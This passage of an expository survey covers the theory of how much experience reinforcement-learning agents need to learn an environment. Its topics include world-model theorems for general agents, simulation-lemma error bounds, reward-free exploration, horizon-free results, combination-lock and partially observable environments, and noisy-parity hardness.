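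Prior knowledge can reduce the experience an agent needs. A robot whose manual lists how often each type of screw strips may need no visits. A robot that assumes all screws of one make behave alike can pool its experience of them. Richens and colleagues say that a general agent "must have learned" a model. Their proof shows only that the agent's policy encodes one, wherever the information came from.

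An agent needs fairly little experience in a small environment where each try is quick. With 100 pairs, visiting each one 2,250 times takes 225,000 steps, which a computer can simulate in seconds. A shortage of data makes the second premise plausible only when there are very many pairs or each try is slow, and when the agent can infer little about one pair from what it knows about the others.

### Problems that are hard to compute

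An environment may also be unlearnable because computing a model of it would take too long, even though the data contain enough information. This kind of hardness carries over from models to agents only if an observer can quickly extract the model from an agent's choices. If extraction were infeasibly slow, a fast way to train general agents would not provide a fast way to learn the model, so it would not contradict the claim that the model is hard to learn.

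An observer who halves the range each time needs only about seven questions to measure one transition with a bet on a hundred tries, but each question has to list every order in which the outcomes could fall. With a hundred tries there are 2¹⁰⁰ orders, about 10³⁰, so no agent could finish reading the goal. Letting the agent accept a shorthand such as "at most 35 times in 100" would shorten the question, but the definition of a composite goal does not include such a shorthand, so this would assume a more capable agent than the theorem does.

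Cifuentes's width-two goals remove most of the difficulty, because the length of a question grows only in proportion to the number of tries. The agent must also be competent at far fewer goals, since the number of width-two goals grows only exponentially with depth, while the number of all composite goals grows doubly exponentially (the exponent itself grows exponentially). With width-two goals, the extraction is fast enough for computational hardness to carry over, at least for agents that never randomise and have a failure rate below one half.

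However, even the best agent almost never achieves the longer goals of this kind. This does not slow the observer down, because the observer needs to see only the agent's first action. But it would be odd to expect training to produce such competence, since a method that rewards success would almost never give a reward.

The argument is strongest in deterministic environments, where every transition probability is zero or one and the bound in Theorem 1 is therefore zero at any depth above one. Suppose each state is a string of a hundred binary digits. An observer who wants to know where action a leads from state s can offer the agent two options. In the first, the agent starts with action a, then goes to s, takes action a there and arrives in a state that begins with 1. The second is the same except that the agent starts with action b and the final state begins with 0. Both options depend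 on the same transition, so the agent can achieve one with certainty and cannot achieve the other. An agent with any failure rate below one must therefore choose the achievable option.

A hundred such questions, one for each digit, identify the next state among 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Richens and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from their definitions if the agent accepts "begins with a 1" as the description of a set of states. If a secret key scrambles each state to produce the next, a fast method of training general agents would also provide a fast way to break the scrambling.

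### Environments with too many states

The theorem requires much less in large environments where chance spreads probability over many outcomes. Suppose the state is a black-and-white camera image of 100 by 100 pixels. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹⁰) possible images, and a little random noise may leave each one with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of coming next.

For an image with that chance, the bound at depth 5,001 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 670 times the probability itself, so even a useless model that assigns zero probability to every possible next image would satisfy it. The bound does not fall below the probability until the depth exceeds two billion. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn rare transitions, but in an environment like this every transition is rare. As they say, the large number of states makes an accurate model harder to learn. It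 also reduces what the theorem requires an agent to know.

One way to repair the argument is to group the outcomes. Many different images show a stripped screw, and together they may have a probability of 0.1. Since a basic goal can have a set of target states, the observer can bet on whether the screw strips instead of on the exact image. A general agent must then know how often screws strip. The agent still has to return to the same exact image before each try, which could take an extremely long time, but the goal has no deadline.

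But to support a limit on agents, the second premise would now have to establish that the grouped facts are unlearnable. The difficulty of predicting every pixel is no evidence for that, because a few dozen tries may be enough to learn how often screws strip, even in an environment that can't be learned pixel by pixel.

### Why small shortfalls multiply

Lu and colleagues argue more directly against general agents in their Proposition 3.1. It covers any imperfect agent that never randomises and chooses its action from the present state and the goal alone. They claim that for any failure rate below one, there is a goal deep enough that the agent fails at a higher rate.

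The proof builds a new goal by repeating one at which the agent falls short. Suppose a robot does one job 99% as well as the best possible agent. If the new goal is to do that job N times, returning to the starting state in between, the robot's relative success is at most 0.99 to the power N. This falls below one half at 69 repetitions and below one tenth at 230. In general, if the agent's shortfall on the original goal is γ, its shortfall on the repeated goal exceeds δ once N is greater than log(1 − δ)/log(1 − γ).

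This undermines one reading of Theorem 1. The theorem implies that an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at every depth would need a perfect model. If the proposition is right, no imperfect agent of this type keeps such a failure rate at every depth, so at unlimited depth the theorem applies only to perfect agents. It still applies to imperfect agents at any fixed depth.

We can infer little from the proposition about whether an environment can be learned, because an agent that ignores the past already fails at depth two, however good its model is. Suppose the goal is to turn the screw and later, in the same state, to leave it alone. A robot that always does the same thing in the same state cannot achieve this, whereas a robot with a memory is certain to succeed. The problem is avoided if something outside the robot tracks its progress and gives it one sub-goal at a time. The repetition argument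 then works, because the robot handles each repetition exactly as it handled the first.

The argument would not apply to a robot that learns from each repetition. If it falls short by 1% the first time and halves the shortfall on each later attempt, its relative success never drops below 98%. In their discussion, Lu and colleagues extend the conclusion to "any non-optimal agent", which goes beyond what they prove. In a summary for general readers, they say that uniform reliability is impossible "in complex environments", but the proof does not depend on complexity, and shortfalls multiply in the same way in an environment with two states. They also accept that an agent may be nearly optimal at particular goals.

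### Learning during deployment

Richens and colleagues propose a way around their own argument. Where nobody can learn an adequate model in advance, they say, an agent will have to do some of its learning while performing its task, and how fast it learns will be limited by how fast it can interact with its environment.

Learning on the job helps only with goals that leave room for practice. In the proof's bets, the agent commits before the first try, so nothing it learns afterward can improve its choice. An agent that learns on the job may become a general agent after enough experience, but it does not start as one. Richens and colleagues note that in nature a failed first attempt may be fatal, in which case an animal would have to meet the standard without practice.

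By the rough formula from earlier, an agent needs 2.25 billion steps to visit each of a million state-action pairs 2,250 times. At one step per second, a single robot would take 71 years. A simulator running 100,000 steps per second would finish in about six hours, but somebody has to know the dynamics already to write an accurate simulator. A thousand robots that share their records could finish in 26 days. A more intelligent agent could need fewer steps, by choosing informative tries and generalising from one screw to another. None of this shortens an individual try. If a bearing takes two years to wear out, a thousand robots watching a thousand bearings still have to wait two years for the result.

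In some environments, exploration can also do irreversible damage. Theorem 1 excludes these environments by assuming that the agent can always get back to any state. For example, a burglar facing an ordinary lock can keep trying codes until it opens. But if the lock jams permanently after three wrong codes, he has only a three-in-a-million chance of opening it by trial and error.

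## How much experience it takes to learn an environment

The amount of experience an agent needs is easiest to calculate when the agent can list all the states of its environment and always sees which one it is in. Researchers call this the *tabular* case, because the agent could keep its estimates of the transition probabilities in a table. Learning theorists have studied it since the 1990s and have nearly settled its *sample complexity*, the amount of experience needed to reach a given accuracy with high probability. This amount depends on whether the agent has to learn one task or be ready for any task it might be given later.

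Most of these results define a task by a *reward* rather than a goal. In each *episode*, the agent acts for H time steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It then starts a new episode in the same environment. For example, if the maintenance robot receives a reward of 1 for each step its machine is running, it can collect at most 100 in a 100-step episode.

### How one-step errors add up

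Suppose the robot predicts how much reward a policy will earn using a model that is slightly wrong about every transition. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, gives an upper bound on the prediction's error.

Let ε be the amount of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. When an action has only two possible outcomes, such as a screw coming loose or stripping, ε is the model's error in the probability of either one. Suppose we run the real environment and the model from the same starting state with the same policy. While they are in the same state, we can match their random draws so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. The chance that they have separated within t steps is then at most tε.

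In the worst case, the real robot earns 1 on every step after the separation and the simulated robot earns nothing. The expected error in the reward after t moves is therefore at most tε, and over a whole episode the errors add up to at most

ε + 2ε + … + (H − 1)ε = εH(H − 1)/2 ≈ εH²/2

With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, this is about 50, half the largest possible total. Doubling the horizon quadruples the error in total reward but only doubles the error as a share of the largest possible total. This difference in units probably explains why *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the growth quadratic, while *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it linear and adds that slower growth is not possible in general.

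The sum overstates the error when the horizon is long, because tε eventually exceeds 1 and no probability can. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, correct this by tracking the chance that the two runs still agree, which is at least (1 − ε)^t. (Their own ε is twice the one used here.) For an episode of H steps, the same reasoning gives a largest possible error of

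H − [1 − (1 − ε)^H]/ε

which is about 37 for ε = 0.01 and H = 100. Lobel and Parr also show with a two-state example that nobody can improve the bound further. In the robot's terms, the machine never breaks, but the model gives it a 1% chance of breaking for good at each step. The robot really earns 100, while the model predicts 63.

The error is much smaller if mistakes don't last. Suppose the model still has the 1% chance of a breakdown but also includes the robot's ability to fix a broken machine in one step. The predicted total is then about 99 instead of 63, although the one-step error is the same. The lemma describes the worst case, in which a single wrong prediction spoils the rest of the episode.

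A robot that uses the wrong model to choose its policy can lose up to twice as much, because the model's value may be too low for the best policy and too high for the one the robot picks. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 out of 100 by the simple formula, εH² must be at most 1, so ε can be at most 0.0001. If each action could lead to any of 1,000 equally likely states, reaching that accuracy by counting would take about 16 billion visits to each state-action pair. An agent with a single task needs far less experience.

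### Learning one task

Let η be the shortfall in total reward that we will accept. (Papers usually write ε for this too.) An agent that knows its task in advance needs on the order of SAH²/η² episodes if the dynamics stay the same throughout an episode. If the dynamics can differ between the H steps, it needs on the order of SAH³/η² episodes, a figure that *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such results, treats as settled. These formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the number of episodes grows but only roughly how large it is.

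The factor H² appears because η is an amount of reward, and the largest possible total reward grows with H. The required accuracy as a share of that total is η/H, and SAH²/η² is SA divided by the square of this share. The third factor of H appears because the agent must learn H tables of probabilities instead of one when the environment changes at every step.

With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and an accepted shortfall of 1, the formula for fixed dynamics gives 100 million episodes, or 10 billion steps. One robot taking one step per second would need 317 years to complete them, and a simulator running 100,000 steps per second would need about 28 hours.

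The number of states enters only once, even though each of the SA pairs has S possible next states, because a robot with one task doesn't need an accurate probability for every next state. Suppose an action leads to one of 1,000 equally likely states, and the robot has tried it 1,000 times. About 368 of those states will not have turned up, so the observed frequencies put about 37% of the probability in the wrong places. But if the robot knows how much reward it can expect from each next state, it needs only the average of those amounts. If the amounts lie between 0 and 1, its estimate of the average after 1,000 tries is typically off by less than 0.02, whether there are two possible next states or a million. In practice the robot also has to estimate how much reward it can expect from each state, working backward from the end of the episode.

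### Preparing for any task

A robot that doesn't know its task in advance cannot rely on this shortcut. After the 1,000 tries, someone could choose a task that gives a reward of 1 in each of the 632 observed states and 0 in the others. The observed frequencies imply an average reward of 1, but the true average is 0.632.

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that first explores without any reward. It must then produce a nearly optimal policy for every task it is given, without collecting more data, even if an opponent designs the tasks after seeing the data it collected.

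Their algorithm first creates a separate task for each state and time step, which gives reward only for being in that state at that time. An ordinary single-task learner finds policies that reach the state at that time about as often as possible. The agent then follows a random mixture of all these policies, records what happens, and turns the counts into a table of frequencies. Given a task, the agent uses the table to plan. The data need not cover states that every policy has at most a negligible chance of reaching, since these hardly affect the reward from any task.

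Jin and colleagues also proved that every method of this kind needs at least on the order of S²AH²/η² episodes, which is S times as many as a single task requires. Their proof starts with one state from which each action leads to one of many final states with almost equal probabilities. An action might make one final state slightly more likely than average and another slightly less likely. To do well whichever final states carry a reward, the agent has to learn this whole pattern for every action. The number of episodes it needs is therefore proportional to SA, even though there is only one starting state to learn about.

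They then put many such starting states at the ends of a branching corridor. The agent can reach any of them, but each has its own pattern, and a bonus for visiting a particular one forces the agent to know the pattern there. With a number of starting states proportional to S, the experience needed becomes proportional to S²A. The agent stays in its final state for the rest of the episode and keeps collecting the reward there, so a poor choice loses more reward when the horizon is longer, which adds the factor H².

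In 2020 the best algorithm, designed by Jin and colleagues, still needed far more episodes than this minimum, with the number proportional to H⁵. Algorithms from 2021 closed most of the gap. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, closed the rest by proving that the extra factor of H is unavoidable when the dynamics change from step to step. Apart from logarithmic factors, the numbers of episodes needed as of 2026 are as follows.

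| | Fixed dynamics | Dynamics that can change at each step |
|---|---|---|
| One task, known in advance | SAH²/η² | SAH³/η² |
| Any task, named later | S²AH²/η² | S²AH³/η² |

In the example with 1,000 states, preparing for any task takes about 100 billion episodes instead of 100 million. The simulator that needed 28 hours would need just over three years.

Most agents have to be ready for many tasks but not for every conceivable one. Jin and colleagues left open how much experience an agent needs to prepare for a limited list of tasks. In *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Zhang (2026) show that preparing for M tasks listed in advance takes about SAH³ log M/η² episodes when the dynamics can change at each step.

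The algorithm keeps one model for all the tasks. In each round it repeatedly draws a task at random and follows the policy that looks best for that task under optimistic estimates, which favor actions the agent has rarely tried. It then reruns those policies and uses the new data to make a cautious estimate for every task. Tasks with a large gap between the two estimates become more likely to be drawn in the next round, so the agent spends more time on the tasks it is least certain about.

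The experience needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, M, so a million tasks multiply it by about 14. The full factor of S applies only when log M is as large as S, which for 1,000 states means about 10⁴³⁴ tasks.

The goals in the 2025 theorem about general agents include both kinds. There are about 200 million bets on single next states with up to twenty tries, and the natural logarithm of that number is only about 19. But an observer can also bet on any group of next states, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups. The results for rewards suggest that an agent needs the full factor of S only if it must be competent at bets on all these groups.

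### Ten million numbers and 3,300 bits

We can also compare the two kinds of learning by how much an agent's finished policy reveals about its environment. A model with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 rows of 1,000 probabilities. Each row adds up to one, so only 999 of its probabilities are free to vary, and the model has 9.99 million free parameters.

Now suppose that an observer knows nothing about the environment and treats every possible table of probabilities as equally likely. The observer learns which policy is optimal for one task, where the reward depends only on the state and is not the same everywhere. If we swap the names of two actions in one state, we get another equally likely environment, in which the best choice in that state has been swapped too. Every policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. There are Aˢ policies that always take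 the same action in the same state, and exact ties between them have probability zero. Learning which one is optimal therefore provides

log₂(Aˢ) = S log₂ A = 1,000 × 3.32 ≈ 3,300 bits

This is about 415 bytes, whereas storing the ten million parameters at ordinary computer precision would take about 40 megabytes. The observer would need the optimal policies for at least 3,000 different tasks to get even one bit per parameter. An agent that is perfect at one ordinary task may therefore reveal very little about its environment, while an agent that is competent at the deep goals of the 2025 theorem reveals a close estimate of every transition probability.

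The 3,300 bits measure how much an observer can learn about the environment from the policy. The agent needs much more information to find that policy, because it has to distinguish the best action in each state from others that are nearly as good. It discards most of that evidence once it has chosen. The calculation also assumes an environment drawn completely at random. An observer who already knows that worn screws strip more often than new ones would learn less from seeing the robot treat them differently.

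### Models that are right only where it matters

If one task requires so little information, an agent can use a model that is wrong about everything else. Researchers call two models *value equivalent* for a task if they give the same expected future reward wherever the task depends on it. More precisely, let V(s′) be the reward the agent can expect to collect from state s′ onward. A model P̂ is as good as the true dynamics P for this purpose if

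Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

for every state s and action a that matters, where the sums run over all next states s′. The individual probabilities can be very different as long as the averages agree. A full definition also has to cover the values of any other policies that the agent compares when it plans.

For example, suppose that when the robot sets off for the engineer's office, it ends up half the time in a corridor two minutes from her desk and half the time in one six minutes away. A model predicts that it will always end up in a third corridor, four minutes away. The model's one-step error is the largest possible, because it puts all of its probability on a state that never occurs. But if the robot's only goal is a low average travel time, the model is perfect, because the actual and predicted averages are both four minutes.

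If the task changes so that the robot must reach the engineer within five minutes, the model predicts certain success, but the true chance is one half. Value equivalence reduces the experience needed to learn a model by discarding information that is irrelevant to the current task, but a later task may require that information.

Even an agent that prepares for every task can have a model with large errors. Jin and colleagues point out that their agent cannot learn every row of the table accurately, because some states are almost impossible to reach. They prove instead that its model accurately predicts every policy's total reward from the start of an episode, for every task. A robot that enters the lift shaft at most once in a million episodes can meet this standard with a completely wrong model of the shaft.

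### Whether long tasks are harder to learn

The simulation lemma seems to imply that longer tasks need more experience. If each episode has H steps, the one-step error has to shrink in proportion to 1/H to keep the overall error within a fixed share of the total reward. An agent that learns by counting then needs H² times as many visits. Each episode provides H visits, so the number of episodes should grow in proportion to H.

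In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that some growth of this kind is unavoidable, and that the number of episodes must grow at least in proportion to SAH/η². To make short and long tasks comparable, they capped the total reward for every episode at 1, so η is now a share of the largest possible total. An agent could earn that total in a single step or gradually. All the algorithms known at the time were consistent with the conjecture.

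The conjecture is false. The crude argument fails because it assumes the same counting error for every event, however rare. Suppose the robot's machine has a 1% chance per step of breaking permanently, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The machine breaks in about 63% of episodes, so 10,000 episodes contain about 6,300 breakdowns, enough to estimate the risk to within about 1% of its true value. If the episode lasts a million steps and the risk is one in a million per step, the machine still breaks in about 63% of episodes, so the robot sees as many breakdowns and estimates the risk with the same relative accuracy. A rare event can matter more in a long episode, but the agent also gets more chances to observe it.

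Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, gave the first proof that the number of episodes only needs to grow with a power of the logarithm of the episode length H. They compiled a finite list of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for any environment of a given size, then tested them without running each one separately.

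Their method stores experience in something like decks of cards, with one deck for each pair of state and action. After each action, the agent writes the result on a card and adds it to the matching deck. To test a new policy, it plays out an imaginary episode by drawing the next unused card from whichever deck the policy calls for. The agent returns to the real environment only if a deck is too likely to run out. The same cards can serve for every policy, so the number of real episodes depends on the logarithm of the number of policies on the list.

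Their algorithm would take far too long to run. Zhang, Ji and Du soon found a fast one in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020). It also needs much less experience, about SA/η² + S²A/η episodes, again multiplied by logarithms. For small enough η, this is nearly the number needed for a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which the agent sees a state, acts once and gets its reward, so it never has to plan ahead.

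Later work removed even the logarithmic dependence on H. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) did so, but the number of samples its method needs grows exponentially with the number of states, S. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) reduced this growth to a power of S, and *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the main term to SA/η².

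The logarithm appears because the value of a state depends on how many steps remain, so an agent's model has to give accurate averages for H different sets of values. Guarding against an error in any of them increases the experience needed by a factor of log H. Requiring accuracy for every possible set of values would avoid the logarithm, but would increase the experience needed by a factor of S instead. Zhou and colleagues use the fact that a state's value can only fall as time runs out. If we round every value down to a multiple of 0.01, the values of 1,000 states can go through at most 100,001 different combinations during an episode, however long it is. Rounding alone is too crude for their final result, so they treat values close to the average separately.

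The last column of the table applies each formula to 1,000 states, 10 actions and η = 0.01, without constants or logarithms.

| Work | Year | Episodes | Depends on H? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2020 | S⁵A⁴/η³ | Logarithmically | 10²⁵ |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2020 | SA/η² + S²A/η | Logarithmically | 10⁹ |
| Li and colleagues | 2021 | (SA)^O(S)/η⁵ | No | about 10⁴⁰¹⁰ if the exponent is S |
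| Zhang and colleagues | 2022 | S⁹A³/η² | No | 10³⁴ |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2026 | SA/η² + S⁸A³/η | No | 10²⁹ |

Every algorithm needs at least about SA/η² episodes in the worst case, which is 10⁸ in this example. The fast algorithm from 2020 comes closest to this, although the number of episodes it needs still depends on the logarithm of H. The 2026 bound has a better main term than earlier horizon-free bounds, but its second term is larger than the first unless η is below about 10⁻²³. These later results answer the theoretical question of whether the horizon matters at all, but they don't reduce the number of episodes needed in practice for a problem of this size.

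### What a long task still costs

The refutation concerns the number of episodes, but longer episodes still take more time. Li and colleagues note that any algorithm needs a number of steps at least proportional to the episode length, H. If the robot needs 100 million episodes, they take 317 years when each has 100 one-second steps, and 31,700 years when each has 10,000.

Capping the total reward also loosens the standard for each step. With η = 0.01, a robot that can earn the same reward at every step of a million-step episode can waste 10,000 steps and still count as nearly optimal. If we instead fix the number of steps it may waste, η must shrink as the episode gets longer, and the factor H² returns.

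The results also require dynamics that do not change during an episode. Zhou and colleagues note that some dependence on the horizon is unavoidable when the dynamics can change from step to step, because the agent has more to learn. For example, if a machine's risk of breaking depends on how many hours it has run, the state has to include those hours, and a longer task can have many more states.

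Above all, the number of states has to be small. A machine with 30 parts, each either working or broken, has about a billion states. With 10 actions and η = 0.01, the formula SA/η² gives about 10¹⁴ episodes for a single task. The agent can need fewer if it knows something about how the parts behave that lets it learn about many states at once. It also has to see which state it is in, since it can't separately count its visits to states it can't tell apart.

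## Environments that no efficient learner can master

The formulas for small environments assume that the agent sees the state at every step and can start a new episode when the last one ends. Without these assumptions, even an environment with sixteen states can require more experience than any agent could collect. Theorists call a learner *efficient* if the experience and computing time it needs grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. They have built several kinds of environment in which these needs grow exponentially. An agent that already knew the rules would do well in all of these environments, so a learner that does poorly is falling short of what is possible there.

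### Combination locks

Suppose a lock has eight positions and ten symbols, and gives no sign of progress until all eight symbols are right. There are 10⁸ possible codes, so a burglar who tries them in turn needs 50 million attempts on average. If the lock clicks after each right symbol, he needs at most ten attempts per symbol, or 80 in all.

Theorists model such locks as environments in which each position has two states, one on a good track and one on a bad track. The right symbol keeps the agent on the good track. Any other symbol moves it to the bad track, where it stays until the episode ends. The agent earns a reward only if it finishes on the good track.

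If the agent can see which track it is on, this lock is easy, because seeing the track serves the same purpose as the click. The agent only has to remember which symbols worked, dial them again, and test a new symbol at the first unsolved position. This strategy, called *directed exploration*, takes at most 80 episodes. An agent that picks every symbol at random gets the same observations but opens the lock only once in 100 million episodes on average.

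In *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) criticize popular learning algorithms for exploring without any such plan. In *ε-greedy* exploration, for example, the agent usually takes the action that has earned the most so far and occasionally takes a random one. Until the agent first opens the lock, no action has earned anything, so it can do no better than choose at random. Krishnamurthy et al. cite Atari video games that need sophisticated exploration as a case where practical algorithms failed.

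A teacher can make even a silent lock easy. One demonstration of the full code is enough, but partial demonstrations also work. If the teacher dials the first seven symbols, the learner finds the eighth within ten attempts. The teacher then dials only six, and so on until the learner can dial the whole code, which again takes at most 80 attempts. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) applies this idea to a chain of small puzzles. Ordinary trial and error fails there because the chance of finding a fully correct chain shrinks exponentially with its length. The chain becomes learnable when the learner starts from partly revealed solutions.

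### When the agent cannot see the state

A lock that neither clicks nor shows the track is a case of partial observability. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that for any horizon H and any number of actions K, there is an environment with only 2H states in which no algorithm can reliably get within ε of the best policy until it has seen on the order of

K^H / ε²

episodes. K^H is the number of codes. The factor 1/ε² matters when rewards are random. If a wrong code pays on 50% of attempts and the right one on 60%, a single attempt reveals little, and the agent has to repeat each code about a hundred times to tell the difference.

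The large number of candidates makes the lock hard to learn only because each failed attempt eliminates just one of them. In an ordinary prediction task, each example can eliminate about half of the remaining candidate rules, so 27 examples may be enough to single out one rule among 10⁸.

In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020) prove a similar bound for environments with a small fixed number of states and signals. The bound is of order A^(H−1), where A is the number of actions. Two states, good and bad, can be enough to produce it if the right symbol changes from step to step.

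Even a weak signal can make the code much easier to learn. Suppose the lock has a lamp that lights up green or red after each symbol, showing green 60% of the time on the good track and 40% on the bad one. The burglar can dial the symbols he already knows, add a candidate for the next position, look at the lamp, and repeat this until he is confident. If he tests each candidate 400 times, he has less than a 1% chance of making any mistake in the whole code.

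| Green on the good track | Green on the bad track | α | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 80 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.2 | about 32,000 |
| 51% | 49% | 0.02 | about 3.2 million |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50 million on average, by trying every code |

The number α measures how much the signals reveal. For this lamp it is the difference between the two chances of green, and in general it is the smallest singular value of the table of signal probabilities. It is zero whenever two different mixtures of hidden states produce signals with the same probabilities. Jin and colleagues show that if there are at least as many signals as states, the experience an agent needs is only polynomial in 1/α and the other quantities. Reducing α tenfold still multiplies the burglar's work by a hundred. If the two chances of green were 50.2% and 49.8%, he would do better to ignore the lamp and try every code.

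Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, call such environments *weakly revealing* and extend the result to those with more states than signals. For example, two rooms may look identical but have different corridors behind the left-hand door, so an agent can tell them apart after one more step. Their algorithm keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best-fitting one, then follows the policy that would earn the most reward under the most favorable of these models.

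*Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines how many episodes any algorithm must use. If one signal is enough to reveal something about the state, the best known algorithms need about S²OA/(α²ε²) episodes, where O is the number of signals, and every algorithm needs at least about S√O·A/(α²ε²), ignoring the horizon and logarithmic factors. The factors 1/α² and 1/ε² are therefore unavoidable, but the two bounds still differ by a factor of S√O, which is 64 for sixteen states and sixteen signals. If the agent must take several steps before the signals separate the states, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten actions and eight steps, the lower bound contains a factor of 10⁷.

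Late signals can still help if they are complete. In *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2023) mention work on agents that learn at the end of each episode which states they visited. A burglar who learns after each failed attempt where he first went wrong needs at most 80 attempts. For agents without this information, Tang and colleagues prove that the total reward lost over N episodes can be at least proportional to √(A^(H−1)·N). For the eight-position lock this is √(10⁷·N), so the agent may lose almost all the reward it could have earned over roughly the first ten million episodes.

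When signals are fully informative, like the screen of a video game, the number of episodes needed to learn no longer has to grow exponentially with the horizon, even if no image ever appears twice. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give an algorithm for deterministic environments of this kind that starts with a list of candidate formulas for future reward, one of which must be correct. The number of episodes it needs grows as a power of the horizon. This makes it efficient, but "efficient" describes only how fast that number grows, and an efficient method can be useless on small problems. For eight positions, ten symbols and ε = 0.1, the algorithm's bound is about 10¹² episodes, while exhaustive search needs 10¹⁰. For twenty positions, the bound is 6 × 10¹⁴ and exhaustive search needs 10²².

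### Starting again from the middle

Many agents practise in a simulator or game that can start them partway through a task. This should help with a lock, because an agent that starts just before the last position can find the last symbol quickly and then work backward.

Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, study two kinds of restart for an agent that has a list of candidate policies but no candidate models. A *local simulator* lets the agent return to any state it has already visited, like a saved game. A *reset distribution* starts the agent in a random state and gives every important state a fair chance of being chosen. They show that an agent with only one of these can still need an intractable number of episodes. An agent with both can learn efficiently when every signal identifies the state and the restarts cover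 the environment well enough. The agent builds a small substitute environment and uses it to predict how much each candidate policy would earn.

The paper left open whether a reset distribution is enough on its own if the list includes the best policy. Li (2026) shows in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with $\mu$-Resets* that it is not enough, by designing a lock that defeats the backward method. The lock has two symbols and H steps, and in its first half the agent can be in four kinds of state. The agent cannot tell these kinds apart because no signal repeats. The final reward depends on the starting state and on the symbols the agent dials from there.

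| Starting state | All symbols right | First half right, later symbols wrong | First half wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verifier | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Neutral | ½ | ½ | ½ |

A restart in the first half picks each kind of state with equal probability. In both of the last two columns, the agent then gets ½ half the time and nothing half the time, because its gain from the good state is offset by its loss from the verifier. Its rewards therefore do not reveal whether it dialled the first half correctly. Only a fully correct sequence produces a different pattern, and the agent has an exponentially small chance of guessing one. Restarts in the second half lead only to states where the symbols no longer matter.

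Li also shows that a stricter condition on the restarts reduces the exponent from H to √H. A new algorithm works backward in blocks of √H steps and tries random sequences within each block, so errors multiply only where one block meets the next. Li obtained these results with the language model GPT 5.6 Pro and only sketches the proofs of the lower bounds, so the results need independent checking. Two algorithms from 2002 and 2003 learn efficiently from a reset distribution, but only if the agent's list of policies also contains the best one-step improvement of every policy on it, which requires a great deal of prior knowledge.

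### Secrets that nobody can compute

In other environments, the agent quickly collects enough data but cannot extract the rule from it. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in a 1994 paper that a fast method for learning finite automata from random examples could also be used to break RSA encryption. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states that reads one symbol at a time, much like a deterministic environment whose state the agent cannot see.

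More recent proofs often use a simpler problem called *learning parities with noise*. Somebody secretly picks some positions in a string of binary digits, say the first, third and fourth out of five. The learner sees random strings, each labeled 1 if the secret positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The string 11010 has two ones in those positions, so its label is 0. The string 10110 has three, so its label is 1.

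If every label is correct, the puzzle is easy. Each string gives one equation about the secret, and if the secret has a hundred digits, a little over a hundred equations are usually enough for a computer to find it quickly by elimination, which means adding equations together to remove unknowns. But if 10% of the labels are wrong, the sum of two equations is wrong 18% of the time, and the sum of ten is wrong 45% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Elimination on a hundred unknowns needs far longer sums, so the resulting equations carry almost no information about the secret.

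With 300 noisy examples, the data are still probably enough to identify the secret, because the true secret almost certainly agrees with at least 85% of the labels and no other candidate is likely to come close. But there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, candidates to check. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual assumption that, once the strings are long enough, no polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random secret with a constant chance of success. Nobody has proved this, but according to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), both cryptographers and learning theorists rely on it extensively.

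Even an environment with simple rules can contain such a puzzle. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) shows that a generator can produce a noisy parity using the same short rule for every new bit, in which a weighted sum of earlier bits determines the probability that the new bit is 1.

Golowich and colleagues used noisy parities to show that exploring an environment can be harder than the prediction problem inside it. Their simplest example lasts two steps and has a hidden state that is either 0 or 1. At each step the agent sees a random string and a label, but the environment reverses the label whenever the state is 1, and also at random almost half the time. The agent can flip the state or leave it alone, and its goal is to finish in state 0. The agent also sees an encrypted copy of the state, which anyone who knows the secret can read.

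In the prediction problem, the learner gets noisy information about the state along with each string. Suppose the random reversals happen 40% of the time and the information about the state is right 90% of the time. The learner can use this information to cancel the effect of the state, which leaves an ordinary noisy parity that is wrong 42% of the time.

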